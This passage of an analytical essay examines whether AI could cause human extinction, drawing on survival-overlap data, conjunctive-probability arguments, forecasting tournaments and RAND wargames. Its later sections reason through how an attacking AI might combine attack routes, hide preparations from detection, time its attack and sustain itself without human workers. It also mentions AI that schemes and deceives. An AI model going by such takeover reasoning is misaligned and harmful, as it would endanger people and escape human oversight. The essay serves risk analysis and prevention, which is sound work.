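Immunity is more specific, although it can protect against more than one disease. The physician Amesh Adalja argues in the same Scientific American article that a pandemic alone probably could not cause extinction, because the immune system is a broad and effective defence. If some people's immune systems handle unfamiliar infections better than average, survivors of one disease would be somewhat more likely than other people to survive a second.

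The number of people who survive one attack is a poor guide to how many would survive another. Suppose that route A is a disease and leaves 8.2 million people alive, of whom 8 million are immune and 200,000 live somewhere remote. Route B is not a disease, so immunity doesn't protect against it. It leaves alive half of the remote people and one in 1,000 of everybody else. After both routes, 8,000 of the immune people and 100,000 of the remote people are alive. The remote people's share of the survivors rises from less than 3 percent after route A to more than 90 percent after both.

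### What evidence could measure overlap

The closest measurements come from public health, where programmes try to reach everybody several times and often record whom they missed. Dyson, Stolk and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and modelling the effects of systematic non-adherence to mass drug administration*, studied campaigns that offer whole communities repeated treatment, mostly against parasitic worms. If misses were independent, ten rounds that each reached 70 percent of people would leave about six people in a million untreated. But in data from Haiti and several African countries, the correlation between taking part in one round and taking part in another was between 0.28 and 0.54, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same people take part every time. In their model, a correlation of 0.4 would leave nearly 4 percent of people untreated after ten rounds, more than 6,000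 times as many as if misses were independent.

Applying their model to the three routes raises the number of survivors from 8 people to between 1 million and 3 million. At the lower end of the range of correlations, a person missed by the first route would have a 28 percent chance of escaping the second and then a 44 percent chance of escaping the third. This extrapolation goes too far to serve as an estimate, because the campaigns missed a large share of people in most rounds and the overlap among the last one in 1,000 could be quite different. People also miss a treatment because they are at work or distrust the programme, and neither would protect them from an attack.

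Some of the overlap has no obvious explanation. *Patterns of individual non-treatment during multiple rounds of mass drug administration* followed more than 36,000 people in coastal Kenya. Children with no recorded treatment in one round had 3.6 times the odds of having none in the next, and adults had more than five times the odds. These figures are adjusted for the personal characteristics that the researchers had found to predict non-treatment. Sorting people into groups by a few known traits would therefore still understate the overlap.

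Repeated rounds of one programme use the same route each time, so they provide less evidence about overlap between different routes. *Challenges Addressing Inequalities in Measles Vaccine Coverage in Zambia* compares two ways of delivering vaccines, using a survey of 4,640 children. Of the 97 children who had never received the routine vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, 59 (61 percent) also missed a separate measles campaign, compared with 30 percent of the children who were fully up to date with the routine vaccine. The overlap was substantial, but the campaign still reached more than a third of the children whom the routine service had missed completely.

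Researchers can estimate overlap without following individuals. In *Measuring the Performance of Vaccination Programs Using Cross-Sectional Surveys*, Lessler, Metcalf and colleagues (2011) used the fact that older children have generally had more chances to receive a measles vaccine. If those chances were independent, the vaccinated share should keep rising with age. In Sierra Leone it was 68 percent among both two-year-olds and four-year-olds. The researchers concluded that 31 percent of children there were out of reach of both routine vaccination and campaigns, compared with 23 percent in Madagascar and 7 percent in Ghana.

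Nothing comparable exists for routes that could kill most of humanity. One direct approach would be to list the places where people might survive, count the people in each, and ask experts which routes would reach them. The experts would have to judge the routes in combination, because separate estimates would not show how the routes overlap. Jehn and colleagues have done part of this work for whole countries in their review of where people might be safest, but a country is too large a unit when the survivors might be one village or one crew.

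Any such list would probably leave some people out. Lessler and colleagues note that if their survey teams missed the same families that vaccinators missed, the true number of unreachable children is higher than they estimated. The communities that are hardest to reach are often the hardest to count. The problem would be worse in a count of possible survivors, because leaving out one small, well-protected group could make the estimate thousands of times too low.

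## What several requirements do to the probability

Counting survivors shows how many people a set of routes would miss if someone managed to use them all. Premise 4 is about whether anyone would manage it. Under this premise, every further requirement lowers the probability of extinction, and the sceptic's case depends on the drop being large.

A *conjunctive requirement* is a condition that must hold together with others for an outcome to occur. For three such requirements, X, Y and Z, the chain rule of probability gives:

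P(X, Y and Z all hold) = P(X) × P(Y, given X) × P(Z, given X and Y)

No factor can be larger than 1, which is why premise 4 is nearly a truism.

How far the probability falls depends on how likely each requirement is given that the others hold. Suppose someone considers requirements X, Y and Z one at a time and gives each a 30 percent chance. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 2.7 percent. If they always hold or fail together, it is 30 percent. If X rules out Y, it is zero. The separate estimates allow any answer from 0 to 30 percent, so anyone who multiplies them is assuming that the requirements are independent.

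### Why sceptics count the steps

People often find a story more believable as it gains detail, although each added detail could be false. The *conjunction fallacy* is judging a detailed story to be more probable than a more general one that covers it. In the case of extinction, "an AI starts a pandemic and then hunts down the survivors" can feel more likely than "an AI kills everyone", even though the second description includes the first and every other way it could happen. People are less likely to make this mistake if they estimate the probability of each step.

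Vermeer's team at RAND drew up a list of such steps. In Scientific American, he names four things that an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as launch systems or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

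The RAND team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. A list of necessary conditions is more useful to a sceptic than an ordinary scenario, because an attacker might find a way around a step in a scenario. RAND did not assign probabilities to the four requirements, but the chance of meeting them all could easily be small. If they were independent and each had a one in four chance of being met, all four would be met about 0.4 percent of the time.

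The last item on the list gives the sceptic a stronger argument than multiplying small probabilities, because success at one step can make the next less likely. According to The Sociable, RAND thought that a deadly enough pandemic would almost certainly shut down the infrastructure that AI currently depends on, which would make a follow-up attack harder. Suppose that the first attack has a 30 percent chance of success, and that finding the remaining people would have a 30 percent chance if the infrastructure still worked but only 5 percent if it had shut down. The chain rule uses the 5 percent figure, since the search would come after the shutdown, and gives a 1.5 percent chance that both steps succeed. Multiplying the two 30 percent estimates would give 9 percent, which is six times too high because it ignores the first attack's effect on the second.

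Vermeer still thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He points out that developers are already trying to build more autonomous systems and have seen AI that can scheme and deceive.

The four requirements are also less independent than they look. In RAND's pandemic scenario, as The Sociable describes it, an AI could act on the physical world through either human helpers or generally capable robots. Once the helpers were dead, only the robots would be left. Robots able to run power stations and data centres without people could also operate many other things, so an AI that could survive without human maintainers would probably have much of the physical control it needed. This overlap doesn't extend to the objective, because being able to repair a power station doesn't give a system any reason to kill people.

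### How a long list can mislead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI would kill everyone, thinks that multiplying through a list of steps tends to mislead, and he calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the standard example. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver named six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6 percent.

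By late March 2016 Trump had got through four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance that he would get through the other two, while prediction markets implied 75 percent. A candidate who wins four contests he was supposed to lose is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chances in the remaining contests should rise. Arbital suggests that people find this adjustment hard to make in advance, because imagining a surprising run of victories doesn't change their picture of the world as much as seeing one would.

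According to the entry, estimates can also go wrong because people tend to pick middling probabilities, so a longer list of stages produces a smaller answer whatever the subject. Someone who wants a small answer will be tempted to add stages. A list may also include steps that turn out to be optional. Silver's sixth stage was the endgame at the party convention, but Trump had already won enough delegates to avoid a fight there.

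One miss is weak evidence that the method usually gives low answers, since events with a 2 percent chance do sometimes happen. Arbital concedes that 2 percent might have been a fair estimate in 2015. Its better evidence is that Silver's implied figure for the last two stages was a third of the market's. Yudkowsky goes too far in concluding that nobody should reason in stages. The chain rule is true, and his objections are to the numbers people put into it. A forecaster who refuses to use it still has to estimate the probability some other way.

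Treating an optional step as a requirement can make an estimate of the chance of extinction much too low. Suppose a sceptic's list of requirements includes "the attacker finds the isolated survivors", with a 20 percent chance. Survivors whom nobody finds might still starve. If they starved 30 percent of the time, the chance that the survivors die would be 20 percent plus 30 percent of the remaining 80 percent, or 44 percent. Leaving out starvation would cut the estimate by more than half.

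RAND's first requirement can be challenged in a similar way, because an AI might ruin the conditions that people need to live while pursuing some other aim. The Sociable quotes RAND as answering that, in the three cases it studied, extinction was not plausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". That is convincing for those cases, since nobody would heat the planet to that extent without noticing, but less convincing for technologies that RAND didn't consider. The intention could also be a person's, and the AI would then only need to be useful to that person.

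### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind is by Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates the probability that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. It considers systems that can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, can make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith gave each premise of his argument a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, as the chain rule requires.

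| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, with very large effects (more than $1 trillion of damage, say) | 65% | 14% |
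| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and the result is an existential catastrophe (his last two premises together) | a little under 40% | about 5% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 percent. Because the total is the product of six probabilities, small changes in each can change it a lot. A total of 5 percent corresponds to an average of 61 percent for each premise, and 10 percent to an average of 68 percent, so becoming slightly more confident in every premise can double the total.

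His estimate is of disempowerment, not extinction. All six premises could be true if eight billion people were living permanently under the control of AI systems. An estimate of extinction by the same path would need one more factor, the chance that systems which had disempowered humanity would also kill every human. The sceptic's argument about survivors would reduce that factor.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares argues that Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate reflects the multiple-stage fallacy. He says that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will drift towards an answer of 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.5 percent for the six steps in Carlsmith's argument and 12.5 percent for the three-premise version in his appendix, and Soares notes that 5 percent falls between the two.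 Soares's own probabilities for the three premises are 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. His rough numbers for all six give 69 percent, and he takes the difference as a sign that he has not fully escaped the fallacy himself.

Soares also explains why the later factors should usually be high. If the first few unlikely stages have already happened, some underlying cause probably produced them, and the same cause will tend to produce the rest.

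Carlsmith agreed with that point but not with the charge. He replied that some claims really are conjunctive, such as the claim that lightning will strike someone while a shark is eating him, shortly after he wins the lottery. The skill is to divide an argument into as many parts as it really has. When an underlying fact connects several premises, he recommended making that fact a premise and estimating its probability directly. He thought three premises were close to the minimum for an argument like his, because AI has to arrive, controlling it has to be hard, and people have to fail at it.

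Part of the dispute is about whether catastrophe or survival has the long list of requirements. Soares offered a deliberately rough example in which humanity survives only if it has twenty years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously. Multiplying chances of 50, 75 and 60 percent for these conditions gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival, so a method that had seemed to support optimism can also support pessimism. Carlsmith replied that this result depends on survival needing all three conditions, and that it might not.

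For literal extinction, the structure is less a matter of choice. Every community has to die, because humanity survives if a single viable one lives. But each community's survival also has several requirements. It has to escape the first route and the second, avoid discovery, feed itself and raise children. Suppose there are a thousand communities, and each has a 50 percent chance of meeting each of these five requirements. Then each has a 1 in 32 chance of surviving. If their fates are independent, about 31 communities will survive on average, and the chance that none does is negligible. If they all meet or fail each requirement together, the chance that none survives is 97 percent. Both sides can therefore list many unlikely steps, and the answer again depends on how closely the communities' fates are connected.

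An overall estimate of the risk from AI may depend little on whether AI could kill everyone. In a more recent review of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave a 90 percent chance that superintelligent agents would eventually exist, a 30 percent chance that ordinary training would fail to make them safe, a 30 percent chance that better methods would fail too, a 40 percent chance that nobody would shut them down after a near miss, and an 80 percent chance that they could then kill or disempower everyone. The product is 2.6 percent. The final factor, the only one about whether AI could defeat humanity, lowers the total by only a fifth.

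Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He said that he had estimated the probability of each stage conditional on the earlier ones, and that people make the opposite error when they forget to multiply at all. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replies that it is easier to state such a condition than to imagine a world in which it holds. Bentham's Bulldog doubted the last stage partly because an AI might have to run visible experiments to develop the means of killing everyone. Harms argues that by that stage the world already contains a superintelligence that has given no effective warning, so he doubts that having to experiment in front of people would stop it. He also thinks that both 30 percent estimates rest partly on the same grounds for optimism. If the second of those stages added nothing new, the overall probability would be 8.6 percent.

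Harms gives an example in which a long list exaggerates the danger. Someone who gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years will arrive at a 63 percent chance that it kills everyone. Nobody should believe that figure just because 99 percent seemed reasonable for a single year. Splitting an outcome into steps magnifies the errors people make at each step, whether their estimates are too high or too low.

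### When one cause lies behind several requirements

A *common cause* is a single fact, such as a high general capability, that makes several requirements likely to hold together. Making that fact a premise, as Carlsmith advises, is the best way to avoid much of the difficulty it creates in estimating their combined probability.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an AI with some very high level of capability will exist. If it does, each of three requirements has a 90 percent chance of holding, and whether one holds has no further bearing on the others. If it doesn't, none of them can hold. Seen separately, each requirement has a 9 percent chance (10 percent of 90 percent). The two calculations are:

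multiplying the separate estimates: 9% × 9% × 9% = 0.07%

starting from the common cause: 10% × 90% × 90% × 90% = 7.3%

Multiplying the separate estimates gives an answer that is too low by a factor of 100. If the first requirement holds, the capability must exist, and each of the others then has a 90 percent chance. The chain rule therefore gives 9% × 90% × 90%, or about 7.3 percent. With six requirements instead of three, the correct figure falls only to 5.3 percent, while multiplying the separate estimates gives about 1 in 1.9 million.

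Premise 4 still holds, since 7.3 percent is less than 10 percent, but most of the reduction the sceptic wanted from it is gone. The sceptic can still argue that the capability is unlikely to exist, because extinction in this example cannot be more probable than the existence of that capability.

The size of the correction depends on how much difference the capability makes. In each row below, there is again a 10 percent chance that it exists:

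| Chance of each requirement with the capability | Chance without it | Multiplying separate estimates | True chance of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 0.07% | 7.3% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.58% | 7.4% |
| 30% | 20% | 0.93% | 0.99% |

In the last row, multiplying the separate probabilities gives nearly the right answer, because the capability helps a little with every requirement but luck, human resistance or the state of the world's industry matters more.

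The example also fails when a requirement does not depend on general capability. Capability would plausibly help with three of RAND's four requirements: physical control, persuasion and survival without maintainers. Suppose those are the three requirements in the first row, and that an AI has a 5 percent chance of meeting the fourth, having the objective of causing extinction, however capable it is. The chance of all four is then 5 percent of 7.3 percent, or about 1 in 270. That is much higher than the 1 in 27,000 from multiplying four separate estimates, but the objective still reduces the total by a factor of twenty. Someone who thinks capable systems tend to acquire such objectives would put that factor closer to 1.

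An AI's ability to survive without human maintainers depends only partly on its intelligence. A very capable AI might design excellent robots, but somebody would still have to build them in large numbers, along with the machinery to keep them supplied. Intelligence can speed up that work, but it can't eliminate the time and investment required. Where a successful attack wrecks systems that the attacker needs next, meeting one requirement makes the next harder to meet, which supports the sceptic's view, as in the case of the ruined world.

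A forecaster who has already assumed a highly capable AI, and has chosen the later probabilities with that in mind, should simply multiply them. Raising them again because the stages are correlated would count their common cause, the AI's capability, twice.

### What forecasters made of the difficulty

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives some idea of how much weight people put on these obstacles when asked for numbers. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants: 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. They went through four stages, which included working in teams and trying to persuade one another. Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the forecasts, they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts and gave prizes for well-argued reasons.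 Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so the results reflect opinion before the public had seen much of modern AI.

The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 (the death of at least a tenth of humanity) was 2.13 percent. Their median for extinction (a population below 5,000) was 0.38 percent. The AI experts' median for extinction was 3 percent, about eight times as high. The experts also thought catastrophe was more likely than the superforecasters did, but by a smaller factor.

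In summaries of their reasoning, teams repeatedly raised the difficulty of killing everyone. One team said that perhaps the most common argument against extinction was that tracking down enough people would take enormous resources. Another pointed to the 2 million inhabitants of the Sahara and to uncontacted peoples, whose number it put at about 10,000. If that figure is right, an attack that killed everyone except the uncontacted peoples would not have counted as extinction. Teams also mentioned human ingenuity, the armed forces of several nuclear powers, and the lack of any obvious motive for an AI to pursue people in remote places.

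Others replied that an advanced AI might develop technologies nobody has thought of yet. Some suggested that people could die as a side effect of an AI altering the environment for its own purposes.

Dividing the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI (0.38 percent) by their median probability of an AI catastrophe (2.13 percent) gives 18 percent. This isn't a strictly valid estimate of the share of AI catastrophes they thought would end in extinction, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. Suppose three forecasters put catastrophe at 1, 2 and 10 percent, and extinction at 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 percent respectively. The medians are 2 percent and 0.2 percent, so dividing them gives 10 percent. But the forecasters' own ratios are 90, 5 and 2 percent, with a median of 5 percent.

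The two definitions also make the ratio a less accurate guide to premise 4. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity leaves more than 7 billion people alive. For any one forecaster, the chance of extinction given that most people die must be at least as high as the chance given that a tenth die, so the ratio may be too low. But the tournament's looser definition of extinction may push it up.

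Even as a rough guide, 18 percent is awkward for the sceptic. It comes from the more doubtful of the two groups, who had seen the argument about remote people, and that argument seems to have lowered their estimates only by a factor of five or six. Their median for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 4 percent, but they put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at roughly a tenth of their figure for AI, which implies that something like one nuclear catastrophe in a hundred would end in extinction. These forecasters evidently found the argument about survivors much less persuasive for AI than for nuclear weapons.

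None of these numbers is very reliable on its own. Participants received earlier forecasts, including Carlsmith's, and several of those forecasts were exactly 5 percent. When the organisers asked members of the public about extinction, the median answer was 5 percent or 1 in 15 million, depending on the wording. Some participants later complained that others had put in little effort. The comparison between AI and nuclear war is probably more reliable than either figure, because the same people answered both questions in the same format, but they could still have shared a mistaken view of AI.

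A follow-up survey by the Forecasting Research Institute separated the arrival of advanced AI from what might come after it, by asking respondents to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply and completely would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who took part had given a median probability of 0.225 percent to extinction from AI by 2100. Under the assumption, their median for human extinction by that date rose to 1 percent. For the twenty or so experts who answered, the median rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. The survey did not define extinction, so some respondents may have had the strict meaning in mind and others the looser one.

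Doubt about whether such AI would arrive therefore explains only about a factor of four in the superforecasters' low estimate. Even assuming it arrived, they gave extinction by 2100 about a 1 percent chance. If they considered extinction five or six times less likely than catastrophe, as in the tournament, most of their remaining confidence must have come from doubting that AI would cause a catastrophe at all. Their median tripled to 3 percent when the deadline moved from 2100 to 2200, while the experts' median rose only to 7 percent.

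## The reply that a capable attacker would plan its routes together

How likely several routes are to succeed together depends partly on whether someone is choosing them. A series of unrelated disasters could kill the same people by the same routes as a planned attack, but only by coincidence.

### Disasters that happen to follow one another

Introducing a special issue of the journal *Futures* on human extinction, Tonn and MacGregor (2009) suggested in *Are we doomed?* that the last people would be hard to kill, although separate dangers might combine in some unlikely way.

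Tonn and MacGregor's own scenario in the same issue, *A singular chain of events* (2009), has three blocks of events. The first greatly reduces the human population within relatively few years. In the second, civilisation and technology regress, and more people die. In the third, global environmental events overtake the remaining people, who are no longer prepared for them, and the last human being suffocates by the year 3000.

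A scenario like this could happen without anyone directing it, but it takes nearly a thousand years, and the environmental events have to come while people are too weak to cope with them.

The three blocks are somewhat related, because losing most of the population would help cause the loss of technology, which would in turn leave the survivors unprepared. Multiplying separate estimates for the blocks would therefore give too low a probability. The environmental events are the least connected, because losing technology doesn't by itself cause a global environmental disaster.

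In *The seventh mass extinction*, Carpenter and Bishop (2009) tell a faster story, from 2010 to about 2080. Global warming comes first, then terrorists and others release engineered organisms, and finally an object from space hits the Earth. Some of these people mean to kill, but none of them arranges the impact.

Both scenarios describe how extinction could happen, but they are not evidence that it is likely. The timing alone makes it improbable that the disasters would follow one another by chance. If three kinds of disaster each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of striking in any given year, and the survivors of one stayed vulnerable for 50 years, each of the other two would have about a 5 percent chance of striking in that time. The chance that both would strike is about 0.24 percent, or 1 in 420. Anyone able to start the disasters deliberately would not have to wait for them to coincide.

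### What one attacker could choose

In a *joint plan*, an attacker chooses several routes together, selecting each with regard to the people the others would miss. RAND admits that an adversary might combine methods, which limits what its study can show, because finding that one route would leave survivors doesn't establish whether another would reach them. According to The Sociable, RAND also made the general point that a method could be less deadly if an attacker combined it with another.

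An attacker planning routes together might not choose the two deadliest. In the table below, 200 million people are remote or sheltered and the other 8 billion are not. Routes A and B each miss one in 1,000 of the 8 billion and half of the 200 million. Route C misses 60 percent of the 8 billion but only 1 percent of the 200 million. Within each group, the routes' misses are independent of each other.

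| | Survivors among the 8 billion | Survivors among the 200 million | Total alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 8 million | 100 million | 108 million |
| C alone | 4.8 billion | 2 million | about 4.8 billion |
| A and B | 8,000 | 50 million | about 50 million |
| A and C | 4.8 million | 1 million | 5.8 million |

Adding route C to A leaves just over a ninth as many survivors as adding B does, even though more than half of humanity would survive C alone. The reason is that C reaches the people A tends to miss, which is the negative covariance in the overlap formula. A planner could look for this pattern, whereas unrelated disasters would produce it only by luck.

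Even so, 5.8 million people survive. An attacker who plans A, B and C together can still choose only from the routes that exist. If none of them reaches remote people well, joint planning will not create one that does. Defenders of the reply sometimes write as though there must be a route to fill every gap.

Each route in a joint plan also has to kill a smaller share of people than a single route would. To leave one person in 10,000 alive, a single route has to kill 99.99 percent of people, while two routes that miss people independently need to kill only 99 percent each. At the extreme, two routes that each killed half of humanity would kill everyone if each killed exactly the half that the other missed. Nothing in the real world divides people that exactly, but the example shows that no route in a joint plan has to come close to killing everyone.

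The remaining advantage is that an attacker can see who has survived before deciding what to do next. If the survivors of route A are equally likely to be mostly remote or mostly sheltered, and each group requires a different follow-up action, an attacker who must commit to one action beforehand has a 50 percent chance of choosing correctly. Looking first ensures the right choice but requires preparing both actions. The blog essay *Extinction Attacks* describes the AI 2027 scenario, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, as ending with one attack that kills almost everyone and machines that then kill the survivors.

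### More preparation for someone to notice

Each extra route must be prepared in advance, and someone might notice the work. If preparing one route carries a 30 percent chance of discovery in time to stop the attack, and these chances are independent, preparing three carries a 66 percent chance.

Joint planning creates a further weakness. Investigators who catch one of several unconnected attackers learn nothing about the others, but if they uncover one part of a joint plan, they may be able to trace the rest and stop every route.

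The usual answer is that an attacker able to hide one set of preparations could probably hide several, which makes concealment another common cause. This is reasonable if the routes require similar work, but less convincing if one needs a few people in a laboratory and another needs large factories, because different people would be able to notice each.

An attacker that plans its routes together can make each one less ambitious. Preparing a single route that kills nearly everyone might carry a 60 percent chance of discovery. If preparing two less ambitious routes carried an independent 30 percent chance each, the chance that at least one was discovered would be 51 percent, and the combined plan would be safer for the attacker. More routes therefore don't always mean more risk of discovery, though they do if the attacker has to add them to a first route that is already as ambitious as it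 can be.

*Extinction Attacks* describes a related trade-off. An AI that spends longer making sure its attack will be deadly enough gives people longer to notice, and an AI that hurries may kill far fewer than it intended. In the essay's example, a failed attempt kills 100 million people and everyone knows an AI caused it. People would probably shut the AI down and hunt for every copy of it. That risk should make an AI reluctant to begin until it is confident of the whole plan.

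The essay also points out that such an AI would not necessarily aim for extinction. Its goal would be to leave humanity too weak to recover and interfere, which it might achieve with many people still alive. The essay cites a scenario by Josh Clymer in which 3 percent of humanity, or about 246 million people today, survives an attack but is completely disempowered.

A capable attacker might choose not to kill everyone, which is a problem for the reply. A good planner weighs what each extra route would gain against what it would risk, and killing the last few million people might gain an AI very little, even if it could reach them. The answer is that an AI that had already won could kill the survivors later at almost no risk, as in the scenario from Existential Risk Observatory. But that answer depends on the AI taking control, and it abandons the claim that a single combined attack would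 kill everyone.

### What survivors do with a warning

An attack large enough to kill most people would warn the rest, and some communities would cut themselves off, as Vermeer expects in a pandemic. RAND's report also judged that threats of extinction would probably unfold slowly enough for people to respond.

A warning could matter more than the choice of routes. If route A leaves 8.2 million survivors and route B would miss 1 percent of them when they are unprepared, 82,000 people survive both. If precautions raise the share that B misses to half, 4.1 million people survive.

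An attacker could avoid giving a warning by starting every route at once, but then it could not wait to see who had survived the first one. It therefore cannot get the full benefit of both surprise and adaptation, which are both supposed to be advantages of a joint plan. It could instead try to predict who would survive, and a very capable AI might do this well, though it would still be forecasting something that has never happened.

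The warning from one attack might not help survivors against the next attack, because they might know nothing about it and isolation might not stop it. People can use the time a slow threat gives them only if they recognise the threat and have some means of stopping it.

RAND has tested how officials might handle that problem. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former US government officials and the rest analysts. They played the senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president, in a two-hour session set 12 to 18 months in the future.

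The exercise opened with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and nobody knew who was responsible. One week later in the scenario, the participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out. The agents had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories, and nobody knew why.

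The participants' choices depended heavily on who or what they blamed. If they blamed China, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese action around Taiwan. If they blamed an AI out of control, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both. In every run they also doubted whether the United States could shut down the affected machines on a large scale, and they didn't know which machines to shut down first. Many thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the AI once it had spread as far as the scenario described.

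Participants said the country had no plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems and lacked the capabilities to carry one out. They wanted backup systems for essential services and a channel to China set up before a crisis. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, but others feared they would wreck equipment the country needed.

These results weaken the claim that time alone would save people. The participants had a week of game time between the two briefings but lacked much of what they needed to use it. Several crises at once would presumably make it even harder to tell who was responsible.

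The exercise is weaker evidence about whether an AI could do any of this. RAND wrote the scenario and decided in advance how far the agents had spread, so the participants' pessimism was partly a result of the set-up. The scenario involved neither an extinction attack nor a search for survivors. Even if a government failed to save its power grid, millions of people might survive in places the attackers can't reach. Communities could isolate themselves without waiting for the National Security Council, and Vermeer's argument requires only that some of them do.

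Governments can at least practise responding. A later *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants about an accidentally released virus that AI had helped to create. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three more, in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. Such practice should make responses faster, though nobody has shown by how much.

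If responding late is so difficult, prevention is worth more. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Someone who obtained a copy could run the system outside its developer's control.

### How an AI would keep running

Mass death would also remove the people who keep an AI working. RAND raised this difficulty for a follow-up attack after a pandemic. In a post, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses it to argue against killing everyone at all. It calls doing so "suicide" for the AI, which would soon die too if everybody died suddenly in a world like today's.

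People run the power stations that supply data centres, and they make and fit replacement parts. AI Impacts estimates that the specialised chips that run AI last about five to seven years. Making new ones involves a few key companies at each stage, spread across the world. Much of the knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

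*Extinction Attacks* adds that an AI would have to take over some jobs, such as running the electricity grid, within hours or days, but would have weeks, months or at most a few years to replace others. Electricity is therefore a more urgent problem than chips, since a data centre cannot run its chips without power.

The deadline for chips is also less strict than it sounds. If chips failed at random, with an average life of six years, about a fifth would still work after ten. An AI that could manage with a fifth of its computing power would then have a decade to learn how to make more chips. It would have less time if most chips wore out at about the same age.

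A reader of the AI Impacts post complained that it overstated the difficulties because its author had not tried to solve them from the AI's position. The reader still agreed that an AI would need people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long. That seems the right question, because the objection applies mainly while the AI depends on people and so has a strong reason to keep them alive.

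The main answer is that advanced robots could replace the workers an AI depends on. AI Impacts replies that the robots would also need skill, since most people have fully capable hands and still need years to learn a particular trade. An AI would have to test whether its robots could run the whole supply chain. People would notice an AI making its own chips or maintaining its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims.

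That reply assumes that a self-sufficient AI would look suspicious. But companies might automate mines, factories and power stations for ordinary commercial reasons, and put AI in charge of more of the work each year. This would openly test whether the AI could sustain itself, and people would regard the AI as a successful product.

An AI might also persuade or force people to keep working until it had replaced them. AI Impacts considers this harder than persuading a small group, because the AI would need everyone with the relevant skills, in many countries, to cooperate. Extinction also would not have happened yet, since the people running the chip factories and the people feeding them would still be alive.

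The dependence objection is weaker when the attacker doesn't care about its own future. AI Impacts concedes that murder-suicide exists among humans, and a person using AI to kill everyone would have no reason to keep the AI running afterwards. An AI without long-term goals might not mind its own end either, though AI Impacts observes that it would also have less reason to seek power and kill people. Even a suicidal attacker would have to complete any follow-up actions before the machines stopped, and it could not finish if finding the survivors took ten years and the power failed in ten days.

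So the dispute is largely about timing. If AI becomes very good at planning long before robots can run an economy, there will be a period in which an AI could design an attack but would destroy itself by carrying it out. If the robots come first or at about the same time, humans will never have that protection. RAND's own researchers take this possibility seriously. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) discusses preparing for robotics and frontier AI as converging trends.

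*Extinction Attacks* suggests prolonging the dependence, for instance by keeping human workers in the AI supply chain and connecting data centres to national grids instead of giving them separate power. Both measures would make an attack less attractive to an AI that wanted to survive. They would also cost money, and a company that automated faster would have an advantage over competitors that held back.

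### A plan that nobody can rehearse

An attacker could practise parts of a joint plan but could not rehearse killing everyone. *Extinction Attacks* gives this as one reason an attack designed to kill billions might kill only hundreds of millions. The problem grows with the number of routes, because a route that works as expected by itself could still interfere with another, for example by stopping the travel, trade or electricity that the other relied on.

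Three routes form three pairs in which one route could interfere with the other, and five routes form ten. If each pair has a 90 percent chance of working together as planned, independently of the other pairs, the chance that all of them do is 73 percent with three routes and 35 percent with five. These figures don't include the chance that a route fails by itself.

Simulation is a partial answer. An AI could model how the routes would interact and discard plans that depended on a fragile sequence. But the model's accuracy would depend on its data, and there are no data on how a world that has lost most of its people behaves. Competent modellers disagree widely even about nuclear winter, which is a single route. Greater intelligence would help an attacker draw better conclusions from the available evidence, but it would not supply the missing data.

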